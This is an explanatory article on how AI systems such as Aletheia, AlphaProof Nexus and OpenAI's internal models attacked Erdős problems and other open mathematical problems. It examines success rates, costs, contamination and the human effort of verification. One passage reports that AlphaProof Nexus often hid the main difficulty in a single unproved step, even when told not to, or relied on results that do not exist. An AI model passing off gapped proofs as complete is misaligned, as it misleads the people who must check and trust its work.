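Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started erdosproblems.com in early 2023 to keep track of questions Erdős had posed in more than 1,500 papers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he built it for himself and thought perhaps nobody else would use it. By the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open. A typical entry is a few lines long, so anyone can paste it into a chatbot. Most of the problems are in number theory, combinatorics or graph theory, where language models have done better than in other fields.

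The problems vary widely in difficulty, and Erdős offered prizes for some of them, from $10 to thousands of dollars. Solving an obscure one rarely merits a journal article, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, so experts had little reason to try. A system that attempts every problem can find the easy ones without anyone having to identify them first.

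On Bloom's site, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one, according to a description quoted in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). A solution to an "open" problem may therefore already exist, or no one may have seriously tried to find one.

### Ten solutions that already existed

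In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT about it and got a reference to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used GPT-5 to find published solutions to nine more problems. Their account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) also lists published partial results on ten others and a misprint in the statement of an eleventh.

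Sellke announced, accurately, that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as quoted in Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references to existing solutions. Weil deleted the post, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

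GPT-5 had done useful work, since it is hard to find a forgotten paper that may not even mention Erdős. Cases where a model writes its own proof and someone later finds an older one are easier to misjudge. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a language model. He believed that a model had, for the first time, autonomously solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

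Contamination is a matter of degree. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a solution in the training data to combining known results and techniques in a way that can amount to real research. They add that it can be hard to tell where a given solution falls on it.

Barreto and Price's next success, problem 728, belongs towards the research end. They obtained a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro in early January 2026, and Harmonic's system Aristotle formalised it in Lean. Nobody found an earlier solution, but Tao noted that people had found similar results proved by similar methods. Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance.

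People also contributed to this result in ways a short announcement would omit. The website's statement of the problem was vague, so the model had to be run again after the site's users worked out what Erdős probably meant. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts a dispute over whether the second run had also used a person's mathematical observation, which would have meant the solution was not autonomous. Tao vouched that the solution was autonomous. Barreto and Price also worded their prompts to make problems seem easier, because they had found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved.

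### Aletheia and 700 open problems

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 Erdős problems then marked open. Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary language, checks it with a language-model verifier, and revises it. The researchers could not have read 700 answers, so they graded only those the verifier marked as possibly correct.

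| Stage | Number left | Who or what did the sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Possibly correct answers | 212 | Aletheia's verifier |
| Answers with a clear verdict | 200 | mathematicians, who found 12 ambiguous |
| Technically correct | 63 | mathematicians |
| Correct and on the intended question | 13 | specialists |
| New solutions, full or partial | 5 | specialists and a literature search |

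Of the 200 answers with a clear verdict, 137 were fundamentally flawed. An answer that the verifier approved therefore had about a 32 percent chance of being technically correct and a 6.5 percent chance of being useful. People had to grade 40 answers for every new solution. The table doesn't count any correct answers that the verifier may have rejected, since nobody graded the other 488.

Another 50 answers were correct only for a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Most of these misunderstandings came from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's site explains which meaning it uses, but the researchers had not given Aletheia those explanations, so some of these failures may reflect an incomplete prompt more than a lack of mathematical ability. Other questions were too easy because of copying errors on the website or mistakes in Erdős's papers.

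Aletheia correctly answered Problem 654 as listed but got a stricter version wrong. Erdős asked whether, among n points with no four on a circle, at least one point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia showed that the answer is no by placing half the points on a vertical axis, at heights of plus and minus powers of 3, and half on a horizontal axis, at plus and minus powers of 2. From any point, the points on the other axis come in mirror-image pairs at equal distances, so no point has more than 3n/4 different distances to the others. If four of the points lay on a circle, a power of 3 would have to equal a power of 2, which is impossible here. In the stricter version, which Erdős had stated elsewhere, no three points may lie on a line, which rules out this arrangement. Feng and colleagues counted the result as a partial solution.

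### Who graded the answers

Most of the mathematicians who did the first screening were not experts in the relevant fields. They worked quickly, accepting that some judgements would be unreliable, and reduced the pool to 27 candidates. The team's specialists then studied these closely and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new.

Feng and colleagues don't say how many hours this took, but the paper has 24 authors, 18 of them credited with mathematical contributions, and it appeared about seven weeks after Aletheia's eight-day run ended. The step that took the most time and effort was finding out whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. Checking the proofs took less effort.

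That step also reduced the number of apparently new solutions, from nine at one point to five by publication. Later accounts, including Quanta Magazine and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), put it at four. Feng and colleagues had warned that their classification was at best an upper bound on novelty.

The 13 useful answers in the original paper fall into four groups:

| Type of result | Number |
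|---|---|
| New solution to the whole problem | 2 |
| New solution to part of the problem | 3 |
| Aletheia's own solution, but an older one existed | 3 |
| Existing solution found in the literature | 5 |

A headline could accurately report 13, five or two of the 700 problems (1.9, 0.7 or 0.3 percent). *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, argues that 13 out of 700 is not a rate of successful proof, because it mixes new proofs with literature searches and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

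Contamination is hardest to judge for the three rediscovered solutions. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had already answered Problem 1089, though the paper's authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from the 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team. The researchers searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning and found no sign that it had taken these solutions directly from the earlier sources. They could not rule out that it had absorbed them in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

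People also repaired some of the proofs. Aletheia's solution to problem 652 cited a theorem that the team could not find and stated it with the wrong exponents. The team replaced it with a similar theorem from a 1998 paper, and the core of the argument, a short deduction from that theorem, still held.

The team judged that none of the five new solutions deserved its own research paper and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. The most interesting was Problem 1051, about whether the sum of a certain infinite series must be irrational. Aletheia's proof used a classical idea but did not obviously follow any human proof, and mathematicians later worked with Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think to generalise it in a paper. Feng and colleagues think the right expert could easily have solved any of the five, but experts have limited time and nobody had spent it on these problems.

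### AlphaProof Nexus and 353 Lean statements

A second Google DeepMind team required every proof to pass the Lean proof checker, so it did not have to read hundreds of doubtful proofs. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran the AlphaProof Nexus system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems in the Formal Conjectures collection. It resolved nine, or 2.5 percent.

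The system begins with a Lean file that contains the statement and a gap in place of the proof. Several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro edit the file in sessions called episodes, and Lean reports any errors after each change. During an episode, the model can make up to 90 edits and five calls to AlphaProof, which tries to prove smaller steps the model has isolated. The search on a statement stops when it finds a proof or has used 3,000 episodes.

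Lean doesn't give partial scores, so Tsoukalas and colleagues had a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, rank up to seven unfinished proofs at a time by how clear and plausible they were. The system converts these rankings into chess-style ratings and usually starts new episodes from highly rated proofs. The ratings play a role similar to AlphaEvolve's scores, but they are only a model's estimates, and a proof counts as complete only if Lean accepts it.

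Gemini and AlphaProof together solved Problem 125, which had been open since 1996. The problem concerns sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the share of whole numbers up to N that are such sums can get arbitrarily close to zero as N grows. Gemini proposed that it can and divided the proof into steps, and AlphaProof proved all but one of them. Gemini flagged the remaining step as too large and split it into three smaller ones, based on places where a power of 3 nearly equals a power of 4. AlphaProof then proved the rest.

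### What "a few hundred dollars per problem" covers

Tsoukalas and colleagues give the cost as a few hundred dollars per problem, but they note that the full cost of discovery also includes searching the statements the system failed to resolve. As an illustration, if the average over the whole set was $300, the search cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine successes. The true figure may well be higher, since successful searches stopped early and unsuccessful ones could continue to the 3,000-episode limit.

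The team later tested a much simpler system on the nine statements, in which Gemini revises a proof in response to Lean's errors, without a database, ratings or access to AlphaProof. With 100 attempts per statement, it solved all nine. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the problems, including 125, but about twice as expensive on most of the others. Neither smaller Gemini models in the same loop nor AlphaProof alone solved any. This fits the earlier finding by Moalla and colleagues that a strong model in a simple loop can match elaborate scaffolding. But the test used only statements that the full system had already resolved, so we can't infer from it how many of the 353 the simple loop would have solved, or whether it would have solved any that the full system missed.

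The choice of problems also affected the success rate. The same system proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, or 8.9 percent, more than three times its rate on the Erdős statements. The sequence conjectures came from the set that Gemini had selected partly because they looked suitable for automated proof, whereas the Erdős statements were those that volunteers had already translated into Lean.

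### Nine statements, seven problems, four clear solutions

The headline figure of nine is a count of Lean statements, and some of the 353 statements are parts or variants of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom later grouped the nine by problem.

| Problem | Statements resolved | What the proofs settled |
|---|---|---|
| 26, 125, 152 and 846 | 4 | each problem clearly resolved |
| 741 | 2 | marked solved, but one reading of its first part is still open |
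| 12 | 2 | two of three parts, so the problem remains open |
| 138 | 1 | a variant posed by Erdős, so the problem remains open |

All nine proofs are correct, and the two parts of problem 12 had been open for 56 years. But "nine open Erdős problems" overstates how many problems mathematicians could remove from the list. Dividing four by 353 would also be wrong, because 353 is the number of statements, and they came from fewer separate problems.

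Problem 741 is ambiguous because "density", the share of whole numbers that belong to a set, can be defined in more than one way. As one counts further, this share may settle on a single value or keep rising and falling. If it keeps rising and falling, the upper density is the highest level it keeps approaching and the lower density is the lowest. AlphaProof Nexus disproved the first part of the problem for sets whose share settles and proved it for upper density. The lower-density version remains open.

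### Human grading compared with Lean

In the Aletheia study, people had to identify 137 flawed proofs that Lean would have rejected without taking up any expert time. In a sample of AlphaProof Nexus's failures, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the model often hid the main difficulty in a single unproved step, even when told not to, or relied on supposedly known results that did not exist. A hurried reader might have accepted such a proof in ordinary prose, but Lean rejects both kinds of gap.

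Lean would not have removed Aletheia's 50 correct answers to unintended questions, and it cannot check whether a result is new. Specialists on Tsoukalas's team therefore still checked that each of the nine resolved statements matched the original problem, while Aletheia's graders had 212 answers to read. This smaller workload depended on volunteers having already written and reviewed the statements.

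Requiring a Lean proof also limits which problems a system can solve. Aletheia wrote its solution to problem 652 in prose, so it could rely on a published theorem. A system working in Lean would first have to prove that theorem unless Lean's library already contained it, and the library covers only a tiny part of the research literature. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their successes are concentrated in fields where the library is well developed.

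The two systems used different models and budgets on different sets of problems, so their success rates are not a fair comparison of the methods. But the seven problems on which AlphaProof Nexus made progress were presumably among the 700 that Aletheia had attempted months earlier without success. A problem that one AI system fails to solve may therefore still be solvable by another.

### Tao's record of AI contributions

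In early 2026, Terence Tao started a public wiki of AI contributions to Erdős problems. It covers work by companies, mathematicians and hobbyists, and sorts results by how much people were involved and whether similar work already existed. *From Solvers to Research* counted the entries in its main categories as of 30 June 2026, after which the wiki stopped updating.

| Category | Problems | Human involvement | Comparable earlier work |
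|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | not significant | none found |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | not significant | found afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | not significant | known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | significant | varies |
| Literature search | 77 | | |
| Formalisation | 184 | | |

Collaborations outnumber standalone results by two to one, and the most common contribution is formalising a known result. If no problem appears in both of the first two rows, people found comparable earlier work for 24 of 81 apparently new results, or about 30 percent. This is a rough estimate, and the share may grow because the newest results have had the least scrutiny.

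A success rate cannot be calculated from the wiki because it does not record how many problems people tried, its categories overlap, and its entries include partial, incorrect and unverified results. The number of failed attempts is especially unclear for the hobbyists and students who tried problems in batches using public models and who, to Bloom's surprise, had produced most of the new results before May 2026. The term "not significant" can also hide some human work. Price, for example, did by hand what Huang and Yang's olympiad loop did in software. He would ask a chatbot for a solution, give the solution to a fresh copy to check, and repeat this until he had something that looked workable.

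### Bloom's objection to the whole list

Bloom has criticised using his website to measure AI progress, because the problems differ so much in difficulty, importance and the effort people had already put into them. Many of the problems AI solved were obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten until the site publicised them, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Counting solved problems gives these the same weight as problems that specialists have worked on for decades.

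The totals are also a poor measure because the list keeps changing. Between the end of October 2025 and August 2026, the number of solved problems rose from about 420 to 565, but the number of open ones fell only from 685 to 652, because Bloom kept adding problems. Some of the problems newly marked as solved had been solved long before. By February 2026, according to Scientific American, AI had helped change the status of about 100 problems to solved, mostly through literature searches. As AI systems solve the easier problems, the remaining ones become harder on average, so a better system could have a lower success rate than an earlier one.

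Bloom thinks some of the AI solutions were more than minor. He singles out problems 90, 146 and 183, which were famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers. Problem 90 is the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. Bloom has since chosen 68 of the most difficult and interesting open problems for a separate benchmark.

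## OpenAI's open-problem releases of 2026

Google DeepMind's two Erdős studies reported how many problems the systems had tried and how many they had solved. OpenAI announced one result in May 2026, ten in August and 372 in October, but did not say how many problems its model had attempted until October. Each time, the results came from an internal model that nobody outside the company could use.

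### One proof from a collection of Erdős problems

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. A finer grid can give more if the unit distance occurs in many directions. In a grid with spacing 1, each point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 5. Four are in the same row or column, and the other eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 makes these distances one unit and gives about 6n pairs. Distance 65 occurs in 36 directions, so shrinking the grid by a factor of 65 instead gives about 18n.

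In larger grids, some distances occur more often per point, so the multiple of n keeps growing, though very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had disproved this. For some fixed δ and infinitely many values of n, the model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. Its proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that 0.014 works. With that value, the guaranteed number of pairs exceeds even the plain grid's 2n only when n is above about 3 × 10²¹, so a search that scores particular arrangements, as AlphaEvolve does, would have had little chance of detecting the gain. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that the model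 built a highly symmetric grid in a higher-dimensional space and flattened it onto the plane. The model used algebraic number theory to prove that suitable grids exist.

OpenAI said the model was general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics, no scaffolding to search through proof strategies and no particular focus on this problem. The model found the proof while OpenAI was testing it on "a collection of Erdős problems". OpenAI's announcement does not include the size of the collection, the prompt, the number of attempts or the cost. If the model solved only this problem, its success rate could be one in 20 or one in 650 (roughly the number of problems still open on Bloom's site).

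After the model finished the proof, OpenAI privately asked Sawin, Daniel Litt, Timothy Gowers and other mathematicians to verify it, and outside mathematicians wrote a companion paper explaining the argument. OpenAI also published an abridged version of the model's chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons. It did not say whether anyone had edited the proof before the mathematicians saw it.

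Quanta Magazine calls the proof the first historically significant one from an AI model, and says that people substantially improved on the result within weeks. Mathematicians also reused its ideas. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five follow-up papers, including one in which Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues show that another well-known conjecture, about sums and products, is false for real numbers.

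After verifying the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again and charted how often they succeeded with different amounts of test-time compute. MindStudio, a software vendor, repeats a figure of about 48 percent in *Did an Unreleased OpenAI Model Solve 10 Open Math Problems?*, but it is unclear which model or compute setting this refers to. If single attempts did succeed that often, four independent attempts would produce at least one proof 93 percent of the time, and the original success was not a fluke. But OpenAI measured this rate on a problem it already knew its model could solve, so the chart doesn't show how the model did on the rest of the collection.

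### Ten results for about $2,000

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten more results, from an internal version of the model it released in September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI called them "a selection" and said that nobody had made progress on the main question in each case for at least a decade.

Some of the results settle a question outright. Astra disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain groups are uniquely determined by algebraic objects built from them. It also constructed a non-sofic group, one that finite permutations cannot approximate. Mathematicians had long wondered whether any such group existed. The Erdős problems it resolved include numbers 146, 180 and 183, and Bloom counts 146 and 183 among the most famous on his list.

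Other results improve a bound without giving the final answer. Astra lowered the known upper limit on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, and raised the known minimum size of a formula for the permanent, a quantity computed from a grid of numbers. OpenAI therefore wrote of "advances" and "new results". The commentator thezvi used the stronger verb "solves" in the title *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

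The announcement also gave a cost of $2,000, which readers interpreted differently. Forbes, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000*, took it as the total for all ten results, while Willison (2026) understood OpenAI to have spent up to that much on each. OpenAI's wording better fits Forbes's reading, since the $2,000 is for "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems". On that reading, the average cost was $200 per result.

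The $200 leaves out several costs. OpenAI's staff used the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean, but OpenAI gave no price for either step. The announcement first credits the formalisation to the model and later says that staff helped, so the division of labour is a little unclear. OpenAI calculated the price at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, because Astra had no price yet. The figure is therefore a better guide to how many tokens Astra used than to what they cost OpenAI. It may also exclude failed attempts at the same ten problems, if OpenAI did not count those tokens as "needed" for the solutions.

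The problems that Astra failed to solve are a much larger omission. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many there were. According to an unconfirmed rumour, the company had made about 500 attempts. The table shows the cost per solution for different numbers of attempts, assuming that each attempt cost $200. The middle row uses the 9.3 percent success rate implied by OpenAI's October figures.

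| Attempts behind the ten results | Total cost | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no failures) | $2,000 | $200 |
| 108 (October's success rate) | $21,600 | $2,160 |
| 500 (the rumour) | $100,000 | $10,000 |

If Willison were right about the price, every dollar figure in the table would be ten times higher. Even $10,000 would be cheap for a problem that had stumped specialists for a decade. The failures matter more to a mathematician who wants to solve one particular problem. If the rumour is true, spending $200 would give them a 2 percent chance of getting a solution.

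Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, soon offered evidence that the results did not depend on an unreleased model. He said that the public version of Claude Fable had reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. Fable had a generic prompt, no internet access and no human help. But Alpöge tested it on problems another model had just solved. Someone choosing among open problems would not know which ones the model could solve, and would also have to pay for the failed attempts.

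OpenAI also published a narration of the model's thinking for each of the ten solutions. eWeek describes these as the model's own reconstructions of how the ideas developed. They can help readers follow the proofs, but they are not logs of the runs, so they are a poor source for counting dead ends or restarts.

### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. This let outsiders calculate a success rate for one of OpenAI's releases for the first time.

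The most celebrated paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros in question lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis places them all on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, explain that the model's 199-page proof clears an eighth of the strip on each side. (Anthropic proved the full hypothesis in November.)

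The release also contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a good approximate answer is hard to compute. Another paper gives a method of multiplying n-digit whole numbers in fewer than n log n steps, a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the running time as roughly n(log n)^0.9999999999999, which, ignoring constant factors, saves less than one step in a trillion for numbers with a billion digits. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects no direct practical use but thinks it would be a mistake to judge the mathematics by that.

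The 372 results amount to 9.3 percent of the problems attempted. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counts only 63 percent of the results as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases. The success rate for full solutions is therefore about 5.9 percent.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. If each failure used the same amount, the 4,000 problems took the equivalent of about 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

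| What counts as a success | Number | Success rate | Pro hours per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% | 32 | $1,100–$10,800 |
| Full solutions only | about 234 | 5.9% | 51 | $1,700–$17,100 |

As with AlphaProof Nexus, failed runs may well have used more compute than successful ones, because a run can stop once it finds a proof. The solved problems were probably also easier on average. If a typical failed run took nine hours, OpenAI used about 91 hours of Pro compute for each published result. The 32-hour estimate would be too high only if the model tended to stop quickly on problems it could not solve.

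Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3 percent with a 45 percent success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A success rate depends on the problems as much as on the model, so the lower rate does not mean the model had got worse. For the same reason, the October figure is not directly comparable with AlphaProof Nexus's 2.5 percent on Erdős statements in Lean.

According to Leech and colleagues, the solved problems include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. If OpenAI tried all 500, the model succeeded on 18 percent of them and on about 8 percent of the rest. The higher rate may be because OpenAI put more effort into famous problems, or because the ranking has little to do with difficulty. Bloom attributed many of the early Erdős successes to experts having forgotten the problems, but that cannot account for these results.

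### One agent, one prompt and some exceptions

OpenAI said that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all the results. Scientific American, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), contrasts this with the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier, on which OpenAI used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars. The low average compute also makes large teams of agents unlikely. Repeated attempts are harder to rule out, because OpenAI could have run the same prompt several times on each problem and counted only the successful run.

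The zeta function paper was an exception. OpenAI said it did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours. The result that attracted the most attention is therefore a poor example of what the model can do with one prompt and an average budget.

Some results also depend on others in the release. One 62-page paper settles whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation has a solution in fractions, a version of a problem David Hilbert posed in 1900. Its proof relies on two other new papers by the model. The compute used for the solution therefore includes the compute used for those papers, and a serious error in either one would undermine the proof. Counting the 372 results as separate successes that each took three hours would be misleading.

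OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 results. Leech and colleagues object to calling these summaries "reasoning traces", since they are compressed accounts of what the model tried. For the other results, outsiders cannot check whether the prompt included a hint, such as whether a conjecture is true or false. Georgiev and colleagues had found that telling AlphaEvolve only the achievable size of a Nikodym set was enough to lead it toward the right approach.

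### Lean proofs, repairs and withdrawals

The October release included Lean proofs for 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or 42 percent, according to Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge. The original total was 722, and the missing three are probably the papers that OpenAI removed because of a sign error. By 10 October it had also repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for work at this level.

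The 17 repaired or withdrawn papers make up 2.4 percent of the release. Seventeen was the count after only four days, when hardly anyone had read most of the papers, so the share of faulty papers could be higher. The share could also be much higher among papers without Lean proofs than among those with them.

Strict checking is important because the model attempted so many problems. About 3,600 of them did not lead to a published result. If the model had written a plausible but wrong proof for each of these, and OpenAI's checks had accepted 1 percent of those proofs, the release would contain 36 false results. The number would be lower if the model reported failure on many problems, as it may have done. This risk does not apply to results with a Lean proof of the right statement.

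Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some results are harder to check than others. The zeta function statement is nine lines long and uses the definition already in Lean's mathematics library, which leaves little room for a mistake.

### The cost of reading the papers

A Lean proof doesn't much help mathematicians understand why a result is true. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards the Unique Games Conjecture, found the model's paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". In messages that her husband, Aaronson, published with her comments on the proof, she complained about irrelevant citations and about earlier results used without explanation of why they applied. She asked Astra what one central construction was supposed to achieve,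 and it answered by combining claims from all over the paper.

In August, people helped prepare ten manuscripts. Giving 722 papers the same attention would have taken an enormous amount of work, and in October much of that work was left to readers. Signal Desk makes a similar complaint about how much work it takes to check the results. A figure of three hours per result includes none of this labour, even though many mathematicians consider a proof only partly finished if nobody understands it.

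Some readers were impressed by how the model had used existing ideas. Roman Sauer, a mathematician who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two very different problems. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Two papers by Sauer and other mathematicians had used it, and both appeared in the model's solutions. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". In his examples, the model found an unexpected use for a published method. According to Scientific American, mathematicians would probably need months to determine how many of the proofs contained important new ideas.

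Other objections concerned the testing itself. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, whose members include Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, and followed the group's advice on how to publish. But the group had also asked AI companies to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". OpenAI refused, arguing that it needed to evaluate its internal models to develop tools for science.

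More than two dozen Fields medallists had already warned in an open letter that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. A separate group, the Association for Human Mathematics, condemned the October release, saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson disagreed. He wanted mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better, but thought anyone, including a company people disliked, was entitled to try an open problem. He also thought a ban would be impossible to enforce once every subscriber had access to similar models.

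Access to the model affects what other researchers can verify, as well as fairness. DeepSeek published its sampling procedure, and Huang and Yang published their code, so others could test their claims. Because OpenAI's model is internal, other researchers can check the proofs but cannot repeat the 4,000 attempts. OpenAI said in October that it was working to release the model responsibly.

### What changed between the releases

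OpenAI disclosed more about its failures as the year went on, but not more about each result.

| | May | August | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | 1 | 10 | 372 |
| Problems tried | "a collection" | not given | about 4,000 |
| Compute | chart of later success rates | about $2,000 for the ten solutions | about three Pro hours per result |
| Account of the reasoning | abridged, for the one proof | narrated, for all ten | summarised, for ten |
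| Lean proofs | none announced | all ten | 42% of manuscripts |

The number of problems tried was the most useful addition, though it would have been more useful with a list of the failures, their average compute and the number of attempts at each problem. Mathematicians could also use such a list to see which problems were hard for the model and whether a later model did better on the same set.

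As output increased enormously, the share of results with an account of the reasoning fell from 100 percent to less than 3 percent, and the share with Lean proofs also fell from its August level. OpenAI said it would add more Lean proofs as it obtained them, improve the citations and writing in later releases, and pay for workshops on understanding the results.

On 26 October, OpenAI tried a different approach with three new results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain problems take to solve. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the model's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", organising groups to study the results and advising on how to release them. In doing so, it acknowledged that people still had substantial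 work to do after the model had finished, and gave some of them a say in how to do it.

### The November results

OpenAI's November releases completed some of its earlier partial answers. In August, Astra had shown that a formula for the permanent of an n by n grid needs a size of order n⁴/log n. The permanent is a sum of products of the grid's entries, and it differs from the determinant, a standard quantity in algebra, only in the signs of the terms. Small circuits of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant, but in the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no small circuit can compute the permanent. On 23 November, OpenAI proved the conjecture by showing that the required circuit size grows faster than any fixed power of n.

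Anthropic had published its own proof earlier that day, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Anthropic's lower bound grows like exp((log n)^(4/3)), which is stronger than OpenAI's exp((log n)^(5/4)). The different bounds suggest that the companies' models found different arguments. Two successes on the same day make it less likely that either proof was a fluke, though both companies may have made many attempts.

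The next day, OpenAI settled how the number of steps needed to multiply two large matrices grows with their size. Its model had found a method in October that takes about n^(9/4) steps for n by n matrices, and in November OpenAI proved that no method can have a lower exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found this proof even more surprising than the exponent itself. At this rate, doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 7 for Strassen's method and 6.9 for repeated use of AlphaEvolve's 48-step procedure.

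In November OpenAI also improved on October's method for the Fourier transform, which took only slightly fewer than n log n steps. The new method takes about n times the square root of log n steps, and OpenAI proved that no method can be faster in the standard model of such calculations. Two further results were in optimisation. One is an algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps it takes does not grow with the length of the numbers involved. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, according to which any two corners of a many-dimensional solid are joined by a short route along its edges.

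Adding up the results from all these releases would count some problems more than once, since the permanent, matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform each appear twice. OpenAI also does not appear to have published the number of problems tried, the compute or the prompts for its November results, though it published at least some of this information in October. Without the number of problems tried, a total would not give a success rate. The November proofs could have come from single agents working for a few hours, or from a team as large as the one OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes.

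## Expert direction and agent teams on famous problems

In September 2026, OpenAI put about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem and had a proof within four days. In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after working on it with Claude for months. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of the seven since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them before 2026. In July, Alpöge and Claude had also settled a well-known question in algebra, and that answer was much easier to check.

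### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, such as the one that sends the point (x, y) to (x, y + x²). This map's inverse, the map that undoes it, is also made of polynomials and sends (u, v) to (u, v − u²). The original map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches area near each point, equals 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse, in any number of dimensions. The counterexample Alpöge found with Claude Fable 5 shows that this is false in three or more dimensions.

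Anyone with the formulas can check such a counterexample in moments. They use routine algebra to calculate the determinant and confirm that it is constant. Then they substitute two different points and see that the map sends both to the same point, so it has no inverse.

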